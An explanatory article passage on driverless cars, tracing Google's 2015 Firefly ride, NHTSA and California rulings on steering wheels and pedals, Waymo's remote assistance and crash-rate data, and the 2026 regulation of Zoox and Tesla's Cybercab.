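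The ride probably didn't test the backups either. By the end of 2015 the fleet was detecting a failure about once every 5,300 miles, so the odds of one during a ride this long were roughly 1 in 1,300. The Texas Tribune's reporter saw two handovers in 15 minutes, which suggests that the cars handed over control more often than the official count indicates, since they also did so for minor anomalies that Google did not report as failures. Either way, one smooth ride could not show that the second computer would have stopped the car properly if the main one had failed.

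Deaths are far rarer than minor collisions, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, and a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph, Firefly's top speed, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. By the end of January 2016, Google's cars had driven themselves 1.4 million miles since 2009, about half of one percent of it.

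Google's confidence in sending Mahan out alone must have come from those miles, its simulations and the six months of checks, most of which it never published. The ride showed that Google was willing to trust the car on a public street with no one able to take over. Google was still not ready to do without safety drivers in general. Waymo reports that the fleet drove another million miles in four states in the following months, with test drivers aboard.

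## What regulators decided and what later driverless cars kept

On 16 December 2015, eight weeks after Mahan's ride, California's Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules for public use of self-driving cars. The rules would have stopped him from taking the same trip in California. Every car would need a steering wheel and pedals, and a licensed driver with a special certificate would have to sit inside, ready to take over. The draft excluded driverless cars, which the department planned to deal with later.

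The department reasoned that manufacturers had too little experience running cars on public roads with no driver. That was true in 2015, but California's testing rules required a safety driver in every car, so no company could get that experience in the state. Google objected that the draft shut out people who cannot drive, the group with the most to gain. A blind person can't hold a driver's license, so they would still need a licensed driver in the car.

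The department relented in later drafts, and its final rules took effect in April 2018. They let companies test cars with nobody aboard and then offer them to the public, with a separate permit for each stage. A driverless test car had to have a communication link to a remote operator, who could follow its location and condition and talk to any passengers. California left manual controls to the federal government. A car could omit them if it met the federal safety standards or had an exemption.

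### Google's argument against passenger controls

Google had already raised that question with NHTSA in its letter of November 2015. Firefly was legal as a low-speed vehicle. The letter was about the passenger cars Google wanted to build next, which would meet the crash standards for ordinary vehicles but have no steering wheel or pedals.

Google argued that manual controls could make such a car more dangerous, because a passenger might use the brakes or lights in a way that conflicted with the system's decisions. For instance, someone who looks up from a phone while the car is edging around a cyclist might grab the wheel without having seen the cyclist. The takeover experiments make this plausible, since drivers steered and braked more erratically when they took over from automation.

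But Google gave no evidence that passengers would often override the car wrongly. Employees in its commuting trial had made the opposite mistake by paying too little attention to intervene at all. Overriding the car is also sometimes right. Google's safety drivers had prevented contacts that, according to its simulations, would otherwise have happened. The argument for removing the wheel holds only if the car usually judges better than a startled passenger, which Google had yet to show in 2015. Even then, a company could leave the wheel in place and disable it during the ride.

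Google also based a legal argument on NHTSA's 1999 review of a Toyota hybrid whose engine restarted itself while the car was in gear. A literal reading of one standard prohibited this, but the agency looked at the purpose of the rule and allowed the design. Google asked it to read the rules on brakes, lights and displays in the same way.

### The federal answer

NHTSA replied on 4 February 2016. Google had suggested that the agency either treat rules that mention a driver as inapplicable or treat the self-driving system as the driver. Federal rules defined a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls. Nobody in Google's car could fit that description, so NHTSA chose the second option and decided that the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

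NHTSA also agreed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. But several standards require things that a car without manual controls can't have. Standard No. 135 requires the main brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control". Another standard requires turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel rotates, and a headlamp switch that the driver can work by hand or foot. The test for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, measures the angle of the steering wheel.

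NHTSA accepted that software might brake and signal just as well, but held that an interpretation could not change the plain words of a rule. Toyota's precedent did not allow such a change.

Testing was another obstacle. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them with set test procedures. NHTSA was willing to let the system, as the driver, receive the rear view that mirrors give a person, but it would not treat the car as compliant until it had a way to test whether the sensors supplied an equivalent view. Google therefore needed either new rules or an exemption, and an exemption would require Google to show that its car was as safe as one that met the standards. NHTSA did not decide the override argument because it raised a policy issue that an interpretation could not settle.

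### Why Waymo retired Firefly

Waymo did not mention any of this when it retired the cars in June 2017. It said that Firefly had always been a platform for learning and was never meant for mass production, and that mass-produced vehicles would bring the technology to more people sooner. The Chrysler Pacifica minivan could travel at full speed and had the comforts passengers expect, and Waymo planned an initial fleet of 600 for a program that let the public ride.

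These reasons are enough to explain the decision. A hand-built two-seater limited to 25 mph is a poor basis for a taxi service in a city with fast roads. The law did not force Firefly's retirement, since the federal obstacles applied only to faster cars.

The law probably influenced what replaced Firefly. A full-speed car without controls needed an exemption, and a decision could take years, according to Transport Topics, a trade newspaper. A minivan with its factory wheel and pedals didn't need one. Google announced its partnership with Fiat Chrysler in May 2016, three months after NHTSA's letter, although the timing alone proves little. General Motors provides clearer evidence that the obstacle was serious. In 2024 it ended work on the Origin, a driverless vehicle without some manual controls, partly because of regulatory uncertainty, according to Transport Topics.

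Delay and uncertainty would have mattered more than the legal limit on exempted cars, which is 2,500 a year, more than four times Waymo's initial fleet. Waymo could avoid the delay and uncertainty by keeping a steering wheel that nobody would use during a ride.

### Driverless cars with steering wheels

In November 2017 Waymo announced that some of its Chrysler minivans were driving around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. At first an employee rode in the back. The minivans kept their steering wheels and pedals, as have Waymo's later driverless vehicles, the electric Jaguars and the newer Ojai van.

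Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Blind people ride in its cars alone, as Mahan did in a Firefly in 2015, and a steering wheel makes no difference to them as long as nobody has to hold it. Finding the right car and the right door is harder, though, without a driver to call out. The app works with the screen readers built into phones, and a passenger can have the car make a sound to help locate it at the curb.

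### Remote assistance

Waymo still employs people to help its cars, but they work outside the cars, providing what is called remote assistance. When a car's software can't decide confidently what to do, the car sends a worker its camera views and a question, such as whether a row of cones closes a lane. The worker can answer or suggest a path. Waymo said in 2024 that the car controls its own steering and braking throughout and can reject a suggestion that conflicts with its sensor data.

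This replaces only part of what a safety driver did. It works well for a car that is stopped or moving slowly and can wait for an answer. It can't prevent a collision two seconds away, and it does little about mistakes the car's software doesn't detect. The software in the Lexus that hit a bus in 2016 had confidently predicted that the bus would yield, so nothing would have triggered a request for help.

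Remote staff also serve many cars at once, which became a problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power cut affected about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and later changed the software to account for regional power cuts, so that the cars could proceed more decisively.

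A safety driver in each car would have handled one dark traffic signal at a time. A shared team is much cheaper and is adequate as long as cars run into trouble independently. A power cut, flood or software fault affects many cars at once, so a company has to plan its staffing for those days or make the cars less dependent on the team's answers.

### What the crash record shows about removing the driver

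By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
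| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93.

To estimate the human rates, Waymo uses police records for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

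The figure for serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small is partly luck, but the 95 percent range for a count of three tops out at just under nine, and even then Waymo's rate would be about 85 percent below the human one.

Deaths remain harder to judge. Waymo's cars have now driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumed a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's main results also group deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

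Waymo has an interest in these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

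The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and mileage data that Waymo chooses to publish. Still, companies have strong reasons to report their crashes, and IIHS made its own decisions about which ones to count. Together, the analyses are good evidence that Waymo's cars, on the roads where it runs them, injure people much less often than human drivers do.

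The comparison is with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It does not show whether Waymo's cars would be even safer with an attentive safety driver aboard. IIHS counted another 25 crashes in Waymo cars that had someone supervising, but nobody can work out the crash rate without the mileage for those trips. A supervisor might catch a few of the remaining mistakes, but with injury crashes already down by about four-fifths, the benefit would be far smaller than in 2015. A service with a paid driver in every car would also lose much of its purpose.

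### Cars without manual controls

Two companies now carry passengers in cars built without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a boxy vehicle whose four seats face each other. In 2022 it certified that the vehicle met federal standards. NHTSA questioned this, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. The agency first allowed demonstration use in 2025, so Zoox could offer free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

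NHTSA (2026) then granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windshield wipers. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency reasoned that full compliance would keep Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Smart Cities Dive, and NHTSA controls how far their operations can expand. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) noted that Zoox still needed state and local approval at the time to charge for rides.

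On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which, like Firefly, has two seats and no permanent steering wheel or pedals. Tesla certified that the car meets every applicable standard, an approach Zoox had abandoned, and did not ask for an exemption, so the yearly limit on exempt cars does not apply. NHTSA opened an investigation the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000.

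A week later the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. Google suggested that reading in 2015, but NHTSA chose the other one. The agency also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Google's removable wheel satisfied California's testing rules, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, points out that removing controls after certification could break a federal ban on disabling required safety equipment.

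Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline and marked its entire response confidential. Two weeks later it opened Cybercab sales to selected customers, as Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports.

In June 2026, ten years after telling Google that the brake standard would need an amendment, NHTSA proposed one. Under the proposal, described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, vehicles that no human will ever drive would no longer need a hand or foot brake but would have to stop within the same distances. Cars with manual controls would still have to meet the old requirements. NHTSA is also developing standards for how well a self-driving system drives, which matters more to safety than whether the car has a pedal. The agency is working on eight changes like the brake amendment,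 and when it announced the Tesla investigation, it stressed that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes them.

There is much less evidence about removing the steering wheel than about removing the driver. Waymo's 271 million miles come from cars that have a wheel. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Zoox and Tesla also use different software from Waymo's and operate in different places. Even if Zoox published its mileage, a difference between its crash rate and Waymo's could come from the software rather than the missing wheel. A fair test would need the same driving system in cars with and without controls.

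Waymo's record weakens Google's override argument. If passengers often grabbed the wheel and caused crashes, Waymo's injury rate would probably not be so low. But Waymo tells riders to stay out of the driver's seat, which may prevent most of the trouble Google feared, at much less cost than redesigning the car.

The wheel is still useful when a driverless car gets stuck, because an employee can climb in and drive it away. A Cybercab has no wheel, so it has to be moved another way. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Elon Musk said that staff were moving stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do this was unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).
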